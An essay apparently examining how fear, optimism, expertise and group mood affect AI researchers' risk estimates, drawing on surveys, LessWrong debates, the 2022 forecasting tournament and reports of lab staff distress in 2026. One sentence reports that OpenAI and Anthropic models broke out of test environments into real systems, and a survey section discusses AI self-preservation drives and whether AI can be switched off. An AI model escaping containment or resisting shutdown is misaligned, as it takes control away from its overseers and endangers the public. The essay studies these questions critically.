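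Slovic, John Monahan and others asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a Mr Jones from a psychiatric hospital. The clinicians were randomly assigned to read either that patients like him had a 20% probability of violence in the following months or that 20 of every 100 such patients would be violent. The two statements mean the same thing, but 21% of the first group would have kept him in hospital, compared with 41% of the second. When people described what came to mind, a percentage made them think that few patients are violent, while "1 out of 10" made them picture a man attacking someone. The experiment tested how clinicians act on a risk they are given, not how they estimate one, but it suggests that years of professional practice don't stop an image from affecting a decision.

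### AI experts and the German public

The closest comparison for AI is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as AI making medical diagnoses, dividing society or destroying humanity. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

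The experts were more favourable towards AI than the public, but still slightly negative about these scenarios overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, they rated the scenarios' risk at 19 on average, compared with 35 for the public. Their average rating was 15 for benefits, compared with the public's −5, and −4 for overall value, compared with −20. They also thought the scenarios were more likely (25, compared with 13).

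Both groups rated riskier things as less beneficial, as the affect heuristic predicts. Brauner and colleagues also calculated how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit when judging overall value. The weight of risk is how much the overall rating changes with the risk rating when benefit stays the same. They ran both analyses twice, once comparing people's averages and once comparing scenarios.

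| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of risk and benefit, comparing people | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit, comparing scenarios | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Weight of risk, comparing people | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Weight of risk, comparing scenarios | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Weight of benefit, comparing people | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Weight of benefit, comparing scenarios | 0.80 | 0.71 |

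When Brauner and colleagues compared people, benefit counted about three times as much as risk in experts' overall views of AI and about twice as much in the public's. An expert who saw more danger in AI than other experts did was only slightly more negative about it overall. But when the team compared scenarios, experts disliked the risky ones about as much as the public did, so it would be too strong to say that experts ignore risk.

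The weaker correlation between risk and benefit among experts is some, though not strong, evidence that they judge the two more independently than the public does. As with the activities Skagerlund and colleagues asked about, the negative correlation across scenarios may exist just because the riskier ones really are less beneficial. Also, because people rated different scenarios, anyone who happened to get gloomier ones would have given higher risks and lower benefits for that reason alone.

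The experts may have seen less risk because they know more about AI. They saw much less personal risk than the public in AI flying planes (−13 against 37), but more in AI favouring certain groups of people (62 against 38) and in AI writing news (70 against 50). If they had only liked AI more, one would expect lower ratings across the board. The mixed ratings fit people who know which problems are close to being solved, although only about 25 experts rated each scenario. On the other hand, Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI was riskier.

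Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity leads experts to give risk less weight in their judgments. Familiarity differs from knowledge, because a person can get used to a danger without learning how large it is.

Another possible explanation is that the experts want AI to turn out well because they have chosen to spend their careers on it. Consistent with this, experts who valued the scenarios more highly also thought them more likely (a correlation of 0.39), while among the public the two were almost unrelated (0.04). This could be wishful thinking of the kind described in the previous section. But researchers who expect AI to progress quickly may also have more reason to enter the field, and useful applications are more likely to attract money and so to happen.

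The data can't separate these explanations, and differences between the two groups of respondents make that even harder. Men made up 78% of the experts and 48% of the public, the median age was 36.5 for the experts and 51 for the public, and the regressions didn't adjust for sex or age. The researchers invited about 450 academics and ended up with 119, of whom 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge rather than as experts.

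The risk ratings also differ considerably from a P(doom). The experts thought it far less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (−76 against −20). They rated the personal risk from this at only 31, well below the 74 they gave to AI knowing everything about them. Since nothing on the list could be worse than extinction, they must have taken its low probability into account. The median expert finished the survey in 9.5 minutes, or less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. This is not much more than the 5.2 seconds that Finucane and colleagues allowed students to make them rely on feeling. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

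### When experience improves judgment

Some experts judge probabilities very well. American weather forecasters are the standard example, because it rains about as often as they predict. But doctors in a 1981 study greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, whereas a doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia may see the patient recover without learning that the patient never had it.

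Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses use it successfully. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Under these conditions a feeling can be valuable evidence. Slovic's slides quote a report on American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who often found roadside bombs after a hunch that something was wrong. Slovic's advice for improving intuition begins with creating a proper learning environment and avoiding deceptive ones.

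This would explain the mixed results for toxicologists. They can watch what happens when they raise or lower a dose, and they largely agree about dose. They rarely find out whether a chemical that caused tumours in rats went on to cause cancer in people, because cancer takes decades and has many causes. They were divided on that question, and their answers correlated with their employer and general attitudes. Many were confident in expert estimates despite the lack of feedback. Only 30% of toxicologists in Britain thought that animal studies show accurately how much of a chemical harms a human, but 67% thought that experts could make reasonably accurate estimates of the health risks from chemicals in the environment.

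AI researchers get excellent feedback on much of their work. Someone who predicts that a change in training will make a model more honest can often test that prediction within days, and after hundreds of such predictions, their hunches about models may deserve a lot of trust. But no AI catastrophe has happened, so no researcher has been able to learn which warning signs come before one, or whether their own alarm or calm tends to be right.

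The feedback they do get may be misleading. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had come off the fuel tank on earlier flights that landed safely. According to a critique in Slovic's slides, NASA counted each of those flights as data showing that it was safe to fly, but didn't count engineers' worries about the foam as data at all. AI companies have now released many models without a catastrophe, and a researcher who has worked on 20 of them may feel reassured. But if each release had carried a 1% chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 82% chance of all 20 going well (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). That outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely with no risk as with a 1% risk each time. An alarmed colleague can reasonably say of the same 20 releases that the dangerous systems haven't been built yet.

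## How AI communities think one should feel

No researcher has lived through an AI catastrophe, so none knows from experience whether alarm or calm leads to better judgment of the risk. People who work on AI risk still tell each other how to feel about it. Much of this argument takes place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members were discussing the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Between June 2025 and January 2026, three contributors posted essays there arguing for calm. One expects AI to kill everyone, another expects it to improve most people's lives, and the third suspects that much of the community's alarm isn't really about AI.

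### Alarm as an older pain

Valentine, in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), agrees that AI is a real danger. But after 14 years in the community, he is troubled by a desperate tone, as if people were "excited and transfixed by the horror".

He offers a possible mechanism. Suppose many clever people suffered some distress in infancy, before they had words or a sense that other people exist. They don't remember it, but it affects how they see the whole world. An infant in pain cries until someone holds it, and these adults do the equivalent by describing the world as horrifying. When they meet, they agree that everything is terrifying, which feels a little like being heard. But it comforts nobody, so they describe the danger in still darker terms, and the group grows more convinced of doom.

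The mechanism would be hard to notice because AI really is dangerous. Anyone who says the community has an emotional problem seems to be playing down the technical one, and people can reject the suggestion by correctly pointing out that the technical problem exists.

Valentine doesn't insist on the part about infancy. His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths turn plausible worries into the end of the world. His parents remember warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Valentine admits that he may be wrong about the whole thing, and that it would be hard to show if he were. A reader who is confident about the danger from AI could therefore reasonably ignore his idea as a distraction.

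So he proposed a review in January 2028, which he compared to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. If the situation then felt much as it had in 2025, but people were still calling it ever more dire, the community should consider whether its feelings needed more attention than its strategy. He also made a practical argument that doesn't depend on anyone's childhood. He argued that frightening people makes sense if their house is on fire, but if it is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear will exhaust them and leave them still trapped.

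Many replies objected to the date. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that most people he knew with short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that a quiet 2028 would fit about 80% of registered predictions. Another commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would suggest superintelligence was further off, but would be little evidence of how dangerous it would be.

A deeper problem with the review is that people might talk of doom in 2028 whether or not Valentine is right, an issue he recognised when he asked readers what they would expect to see if he was. Suppose such talk is 95% likely if it comes from old distress, and 90% likely if people are responding sensibly to a real danger. Hearing it would then multiply the odds in favour of his theory by only about 1.06. His condition that little should have changed by then also looks hard to meet. In the summer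 of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

One commenter suggested a way to test, without waiting, whether a community is driven by feeling or strategy. A community driven by feeling should spend too much time on topics that are more gripping than useful, which in the commenter's view include the date when AI will arrive. One driven by strategy should spend more time on useful but less gripping topics, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The commenter's impression was that AI safety contains both kinds of people, and that most are the emotional kind. This is a better test than Valentine's, but it only works if people agree on what is strategically useful, and they often don't.

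Another reader thought that believing in doom could be a comfort, because people who expect the world to end soon don't have to deal with overdue bills or a sink full of dishes. Avoiding these problems would keep them alarmed, whereas Gowers suspected that he had stayed calm by avoiding the subject of AI.

Some readers didn't recognise themselves in this. One found a catastrophe before 2030 quite plausible but wasn't frightened by default, and became stressed only when a company announced something that might be a breakthrough. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, said it had been "really nice, psychologically" when his forecasts began to lengthen. In both cases the feeling seems to have followed the estimate. But these are self-reports, and people couldn't see the mechanism Valentine describes in themselves.

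### Staying sane while expecting the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligent AI for over two decades and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Journalists sometimes ask him how he copes with the end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he answers that he dislikes drama and remembers that the end of the world isn't about him.

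Yudkowsky writes fiction, and he sees the character who goes mad as doom approaches as a cliché that he declines to act out. He is also impatient with people who put their own feelings at the centre of the story. Long before modern AI, he met someone who expected to build a general AI. After talking to him, that person began to agonise about having nearly destroyed the world. The person's new way of being the main character exasperated Yudkowsky more than the overconfidence did.

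His third method is to decide to stay sane. He thinks the brain stores plans for its next actions in a form that feels like a prediction. When he can't get out of bed, he replaces the mental image of lying there with one of getting up, and then his body does it. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself going insane. He thinks people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to go insane are more likely to do so.

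Yudkowsky says the trick doesn't involve self-deception, which could distort his estimates. He says he keeps questions of fact completely separate from questions about what would be useful to believe. He treats the image of getting up as a plan and doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. If he manages the same separation with AI, his calm doesn't change his estimate of the danger, and it would count as equanimity as defined at the start. But only he can observe whether he manages it, and he expects almost nobody to be able to copy him.

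Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, replied that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. Someone who has always wanted to leave a mark on the world may have no idea how to live if the world is going to end. Another commenter worried that composure can rest on contempt. A person who stays calm by dismissing whoever disturbs them may also dismiss people they could learn from, and so end up less well informed.

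One reader doubted that staying calm takes special skill, since many people say that AI might kill everyone, perhaps even tomorrow, and carry on with their lives. But an AI researcher wrote that he had no plans to go insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying". He had been sleeping badly while reading *The Precipice*, a book about extinction risks, at bedtime. He didn't connect the two until his girlfriend did, and he slept well once he stopped. Even a specialist can fail to notice where a bad feeling comes from, and people are most likely to let a feeling affect unrelated judgments when they don't know its source.

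### "You will be OK"

In December 2025 a young LessWrong member posted an essay about turning 20 in what was probably the time before an apocalypse. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), read it and became worried about the forum's younger readers. His *You will be OK* (2026) advises them to take sensible precautions, as they would wear a seat belt, and then put the danger out of their minds. Americans and Russians lived with a real chance of nuclear war for decades and still went about their lives.

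If doom has a probability X that a person can't influence, Barak says, they should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. The reasoning is easy to write down. Let D be how good a person's life is if doom comes and V how good it is if doom doesn't come. The expected value of a plan is then:

X × D + (1 − X) × V

If D is the same whatever the person does, the choice between plans depends only on V. The best plan is then the same whether X is 2% or 60%, so a reader can follow the advice without deciding what X is.

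The weak point is that D may differ between plans. If a catastrophe comes in ten years, people still have those ten years to live, and some plans make better use of them. A commenter who had worked with hospice patients argued that somebody with a high P(doom) might sensibly put family before career for a while. In the commenter's experience, the patients most at peace had generally fully accepted that they were dying, and being told not to worry could get in the way of that acceptance. Barak thought the comparison was far off because he believes doom is much less likely than a hospice patient's death.

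Readers also objected to the title. One pointed out that "You will be OK" is a factual claim, while most of the essay is advice about how to live, which could be good even if the claim is false. In a note added on 1 January, Barak wrote that he thinks the most likely outcome is a vast improvement in most people's lives, that he can't guarantee it, and that people should in any case live as though they will be OK.

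Several younger readers said Barak had misunderstood their fears. One, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction, set that risk aside and described the dread of choosing a career when experts can't agree whether AI will change little or take over almost all work. For this reader, the uncertainty itself was the problem, so Barak's repeated reminders that nobody knows didn't help. Another compared him to a person on a hill telling villagers on the beach not to worry about a tsunami. Barak answered that nobody is safe if the danger is extinction, but accepted that he was much better protected against losing a job.

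A different commenter worried that AI companies select very strongly for optimists, whether or not optimism is justified. If so, Barak's confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pessimist would have been less likely to hold his job. Somebody else replied that if many well-informed employees still think AI could destroy humanity despite this selection, their worry is stronger evidence of danger. Both points are sound, provided that companies do select for optimism. Anthropic, however, may attract worried people because it presents itself as the cautious company.

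### Whether a calm person really believes it

All three essays recommend less distress. Some people conclude instead that a person who believes AI may kill everyone and feels nothing hasn't absorbed the belief.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a careful version of this argument in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that he took the danger less seriously at a gut level than in his considered opinion, and that seeing better models made it feel more real. He argued that people who can foresee becoming more worried once they see advanced AI should be more worried already. This follows from probability theory, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later. Suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 5% today, but thinks there is an 80% chance that a closer look at advanced AI will raise her estimate to 30%, and a 20% chance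 that it will stay at 5%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

The argument shows that a lack of feeling can accompany an estimate that is too low, but not that everyone who is calm has underestimated the risk. One commenter on Barak's essay thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, but finds that feeling this deeply makes him much worse at reducing the risk. He added that most people's fear reaches its limit at harms far smaller than extinction. That fits the experiments on probability neglect, in which people reacted to a possible electric shock about as strongly at 1% as at 99%. If people feel about as much fear at 5% as at 50%, we can't tell from the strength of their fear which of the two they believe.

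That commenter also suggested looking at climate activism, though nobody in the exchange had data. His impression was that activists who feel obliged to be as gloomy as possible get less done, partly because distress takes up their time and partly because they dismiss real progress. Another reader objected to the comparison because, in this reader's view, people who think climate change will probably wipe out humanity are mistaken, and people who hold one badly mistaken belief may be less effective for other reasons.

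Some people also defend anger. When a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger replied with his estimate of more than 10%, and Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found that reply more shocking than the resignation. The case for outrage, summed up in the title, is that if a company's own staff say its product may kill billions of people, a reader who works on accepting this calmly helps make it normal. Barak drew the same anger from the reader at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected to being told to lighten up by someone earning millions from what might be humanity's biggest mistake.

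This kind of outrage is mostly about who has the right to impose a risk on others, so a 1% risk can justify it as much as a 10% risk.

### The mood inside the laboratories in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He then told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too. In the interview, summarised in The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he said that some colleagues were quietly making backup plans and a few were thinking of buying property in the countryside in case society became unstable. He said most still believed that AI could do great good, for instance against disease, but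 worried that something terrible might happen first.

Coxon's account of his own beliefs deserves to be taken seriously. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making the company's technology sound powerful. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, but it isn't evidence that his estimate of the danger is right.

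He is a weaker witness to other people's feelings. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Someone alarmed enough to resign probably spent much of that time talking to others who were alarmed, and he could have known dozens of them even if only a tenth of the staff felt that way. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, but colleagues who were content had little reason to join in. He also claimed that some executives and senior researchers are much more afraid than they admit in public, but Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that outsiders can't verify this.

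The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that stress was growing among people who build AI and test its safety. According to a South Korean newspaper account, Lee's *“Are we making a monster?”* (2026), several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken mental health leave or received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense work of testing each new model before its release and how unexpectedly fast AI was spreading and improving.

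Four sources agree, so this probably happened, but they can't show whether the institute's staff take more sick leave than people in other demanding jobs. They also gave both overwork and fear as causes. Long hours before a deadline produce incidental emotion, which isn't evidence about the danger from AI. Shock at how fast the models are improving is integral emotion, and may be a reasonable response to what the testers have seen. Either might influence an exhausted tester who gives a high P(doom), and the tester might not be able to tell which.

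### When the feeling and the estimate don't match

People's feelings about AI don't reliably follow from how likely they think a catastrophe is. The table sorts some of the people in these debates by how they feel and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The last cell has an invented example because nobody in the debates clearly belongs there.

| | Thinks a catastrophe is quite likely | Thinks a catastrophe is unlikely |
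|---|---|---|
| Calm | Yudkowsky, who expects the world to end unless it changes course | Barak, who thinks a good future is likeliest; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has called claims of extinction "complete nonsense" |
| Alarmed | Coxon, who sees "a strong chance" that AI will end humanity unless companies slow down | A parent who puts the risk at 1% and is horrified that anyone would run it |

The table shows that all four combinations are possible, but it does not show how common each one is. Fear and high estimates of risk may well go together among AI researchers, as they do among people worried about climate change. Even people in the same cell can differ a great deal. Barak thinks the danger is real enough to work on, while Huang dismisses it.

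Calling one organisation fear-driven and another equanimity-driven can also describe a tendency, but it doesn't show what the people there work on. In his resignation post, as reported by Fortune (2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are locked in a race. But Barak, who is calm, works at OpenAI on reducing the danger, and the frightened staff Coxon describes at Anthropic were building some of the most powerful models in the world.

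Fear of what a rival might do with AI is also a reason for a company to speed up. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. A company that also fears what AI itself might do has a reason to slow down, but with both fears it could be more frightened than its competitors and move just as fast.

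### How a group's mood could reach its members' estimates

Joining a gloomy or cheerful organisation might change a researcher's P(doom), and Bénabou's model of collective denial offers one explanation. A group's mood can also affect the estimates its members state in at least four simpler ways.

The simplest reason a community's average estimate of risk can change is that people join and leave. A company might have 100 researchers, half of whom put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If 30 of the worried ones resign, the average falls to about 7%, although nobody has changed their mind. New recruits then hear mostly reassuring opinions, and some may adjust their own. The reverse can happen on a forum about AI doom, where members who stop worrying have less reason to keep posting.

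Valentine suggested that ideas about AI spread partly according to how much doom they predict, so the frightening versions become more common whether or not they are accurate. Habryka agreed that forecasts of very short timelines get more than their share of attention, but he thought there was a decent reason for this, since a danger that may arrive soon needs action soon. Another commenter replied that this reasoning isn't why such forecasts spread, so they are unlikely to get the right amount of attention.

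Coxon's own story became more alarming as news outlets retold it. In The News International's account, he described frightened colleagues and the beliefs of most researchers. Hougaard's *Forlod sit job i protest* (2026), an article in a Danish tabloid, presented him as describing every employee of the AI companies.

In 2018 the psychologists Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills studied this process in an experiment. The first person in each chain read balanced information about either nuclear power, which people dread, or food additives, which they dread much less. Each person then wrote a message for the next. The messages grew more negative along the chain, especially those about nuclear power, and people who received more negative messages came to see more risk. Showing some of them the original balanced information didn't undo the effect. Knowing more about the subject weakened it, so researchers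 may be less susceptible.

Praise has a similar effect on what people repeat. Andrew Ng claims that attention makes individuals more alarmist, but a community decides what to praise. He adds in The Batch that warnings let companies and politicians present themselves as rescuers by promising that their product or law will be the safe one. A laboratory that admires composure could reward reassurance in the same way, and its staff might grow more confident over time. Ng prefers to argue about policies rather than motives, and asks people to be open about their own motives. He says he strongly favours open-source AI, which safety rules might restrict.

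Moods can also pass from one person to another without argument. The organisational psychologist Sigal Barsade tested this emotional contagion in 2002. Small groups of business students had to divide a pool of bonus money among employees, and each group included an actor posing as a student. Depending on the group, the actor was cheerful, serene, irritable or gloomy. The other members' moods shifted towards the actor's, according to both their own reports and observers who rated them on video. In groups with a pleasant actor, people also cooperated more and argued less.

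Barsade didn't ask anyone to estimate a risk, so her experiment supports only the claim that moods spread within a group. The evidence that moods affect risk estimates comes from the studies of incidental fear described earlier. A mood caught from a colleague would probably have a smaller effect than one an experimenter sets out to produce, but a researcher may catch it again every working day.

Finally, people are judged for their tone, and groups differ on which tone is right. Some commenters on Barak's essay described a worry that anyone who isn't frightened enough will become complacent, and Barak had seen the same pressure among people concerned about climate change. Outside such groups, people who sound alarmed lose respect. After Coxon's interview, Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said that asking him about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician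 about climate change.

A 1968 experiment suggests that this pressure can change what people believe as well as what they say. Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who glanced at it and carried on writing. When three real students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in just three of eight groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

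Latané and Darley argued that people try to look composed in front of others, and then take each other's composure as a sign that nothing is wrong. Most of the students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some said it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They may have made this up to excuse themselves, but if they were telling the truth, other people's calm had lowered their estimate of the danger.

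Yudkowsky used this experiment in a 2017 essay to argue that people were waiting for permission to worry about AI. If Coxon is right that senior figures hide their fear, their staff are in a similar position to the students in the smoke. The reverse could happen on a forum where everyone sounds desperate. A newcomer might take the tone as evidence of danger, when some members are only trying not to seem complacent.

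## What AI risk estimates show about fear and optimism

No published study appears to have tested whether frightened AI researchers give higher risk estimates by asking them how afraid they are and what probability they put on a catastrophe. The closest is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a survey of the American public. It found that people who were less lonely and less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and low mood) tended to view AI's impact more favourably. This fits the idea that temperament affects views of AI, but the survey measured the attitudes of laypeople, most of whom rejected talk of doom.

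Surveys of AI researchers' beliefs can still test the explanations indirectly, because each one predicts something different. If general gloom raises estimates, people who worry most about AI should also give higher odds to unrelated dangers. If people disagree because some don't know the arguments, they should converge after explaining their reasoning to each other. If selection matters, people who join a field or answer a survey should differ from those who don't. If people differ in worldview, meaning their general assumptions about how the world works, such as how suddenly it can change, their forecasts should differ even for events that nobody fears.

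### Who knows the arguments

The beliefs of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off if it behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control once it was advanced enough.

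Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems will pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their final goal is. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

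Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research on it than from disagreement with that research. If so, lack of knowledge explains the scepticism, and emotion plays little part. But the relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since a person who finds the first argument unconvincing has little reason to read on and learn the vocabulary. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so each side has some grounds for calling the other uninformed.

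The safety researchers differed most from the other groups. Their average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. But all nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been fellows on the Cambridge programme that supported the survey.

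Self-selection is a further problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, perhaps because they already found the subject interesting. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If people who think so were twice as likely to reply as people who don't, the true share would be about 63%, still a majority (0.77 / 2 = 0.385, and 0.385 / (0.385 + 0.23) ≈ 0.63).

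The survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on emotion. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the same statements before and after. One text was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, which Field picked for its emotional effect. Another was a magazine article about AI misuse that never mentioned extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read, and one dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

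The experiment was too small to show that experts are immune to frightening stories. Only 87 people reached it, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, it could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if their effects differed by at least about 0.85 standard deviations, whereas fear induced in laboratories has moved risk judgments by about 0.3. The survey also didn't measure whether the scenario frightened anyone.

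### Wanting AI soon and trusting the off switch

Field also asked when we should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn AI off, averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted it never to be built disagreed, averaging 1.8.

This looks like motivated reasoning. A researcher who badly wants AGI, perhaps because it might cure diseases, would like to believe that it is safe, and "we can turn it off" is a comforting thought. Someone who hates the idea of AGI has the opposite incentive and may be too quick to dismiss the idea that we could turn it off.

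A person with no bias at all would show the same pattern, though. Suppose people want AGI soon if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm:

B > p × L

Here B is the benefit, p the probability of losing control and L the loss if that happens. Someone who is confident that the off switch will work will assign a low p, and so is more likely to want AGI soon. Someone who thinks a clever machine would prevent people from switching it off will assign a high p and want to wait. In both cases the preference follows from the belief, as it should.

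An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing only B, as Finucane and colleagues did when they told students only about the benefits of nuclear power. Researchers would read that AGI is likely to be much less useful than they had thought, then rate the off switch again. An unbiased person might become less keen on AGI but would have no reason to lose confidence in the switch. If confidence in the switch also fell, that would suggest that researchers had believed in it partly because they wanted AGI. Field's survey measured the preference and the belief without changing either, so its results fit both accounts.

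### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to get people with different views of catastrophe to debate each other. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, and then in mixed teams.

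The experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap on extinction is about 1.8 in log-odds. If the laboratory results carried over to AI researchers, fear would shift their estimates by roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so the gap is two to three times as large as that shift.

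The experts may have known more about the dangers, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to become experts. Clancy (2024) used the tournament's data in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to look for a third possibility, that some people are pessimistic in general and so give higher estimates for any danger.

### The odds of an asteroid

If pessimism adds the same amount to the log-odds of every disaster, it should be easiest to see in forecasts of a disaster unrelated to AI. Participants in the tournament made one such forecast when they estimated the chance that a natural cause, such as an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare, would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Clancy divided respondents into thirds by how concerned they were about AI.

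| Respondents | Chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Third most concerned about AI | 0.14% |
| Third least concerned about AI | 0.01% |

The most concerned third gave odds 14 times as high, a difference of 2.6 in log-odds, even though nothing that happens in AI makes an asteroid more likely. Clancy concluded that either the experts were too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters were too optimistic, and thought the former more plausible. People who overestimate catastrophes are more likely to study them for a living and will rarely find out that an estimate was too high, whereas an overly optimistic superforecaster would lose points in repeated tournaments. This is a selection effect acting on a bias, so it involves two of the explanations. The toxicologists described earlier showed a similar pattern, since those who saw more risk in nuclear power also tended to see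 more in street drugs.

The tournament's results come closer than any other evidence on AI risk estimates to showing a general gloom. But the tournament didn't measure anyone's mood, and the same figures could have other causes. Some people seldom use numbers below 0.1%. They might write 0.1% for an asteroid and 5% for AI to mean "almost impossible" and "unlikely", while a superforecaster who is used to tiny probabilities writes 0.01% and 0.5%. Their answers would then differ on every question because of how they use numbers, regardless of how they feel.

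The higher figure may also be more accurate. Over 78 years, a 0.14% chance corresponds to one such disaster about every 56,000 years, and a 0.01% chance to one every 780,000. Geologists think the very largest volcanic eruptions happen every few tens of thousands of years, though it is far from clear that one would kill a tenth of humanity. People who worry about AI may know this because they have read more about other catastrophes.

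A person's worldview could also push their estimates of different risks in the same direction, whether they are cheerful or gloomy. Somebody who assumes the next century will look much like the last will give lower odds to both asteroids and rogue AI than somebody who takes sudden breaks in history seriously.

Clancy had a further reason to trust the lower estimates. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower risks. The best fifth of experts at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst fifth put it at 32%. The best predictors may have understood both sides, but people also often assume that others think roughly as they do. If most forecasts are low, anyone with a low forecast who makes this assumption will predict the others well without understanding them.

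### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each group's probabilities with what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
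| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four questions. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so their combined weight as evidence is probably closer to that of a single question, which favoured the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios of the groups' probabilities gives about 65 to 1, but that would be the right figure only if the outcomes were independent.

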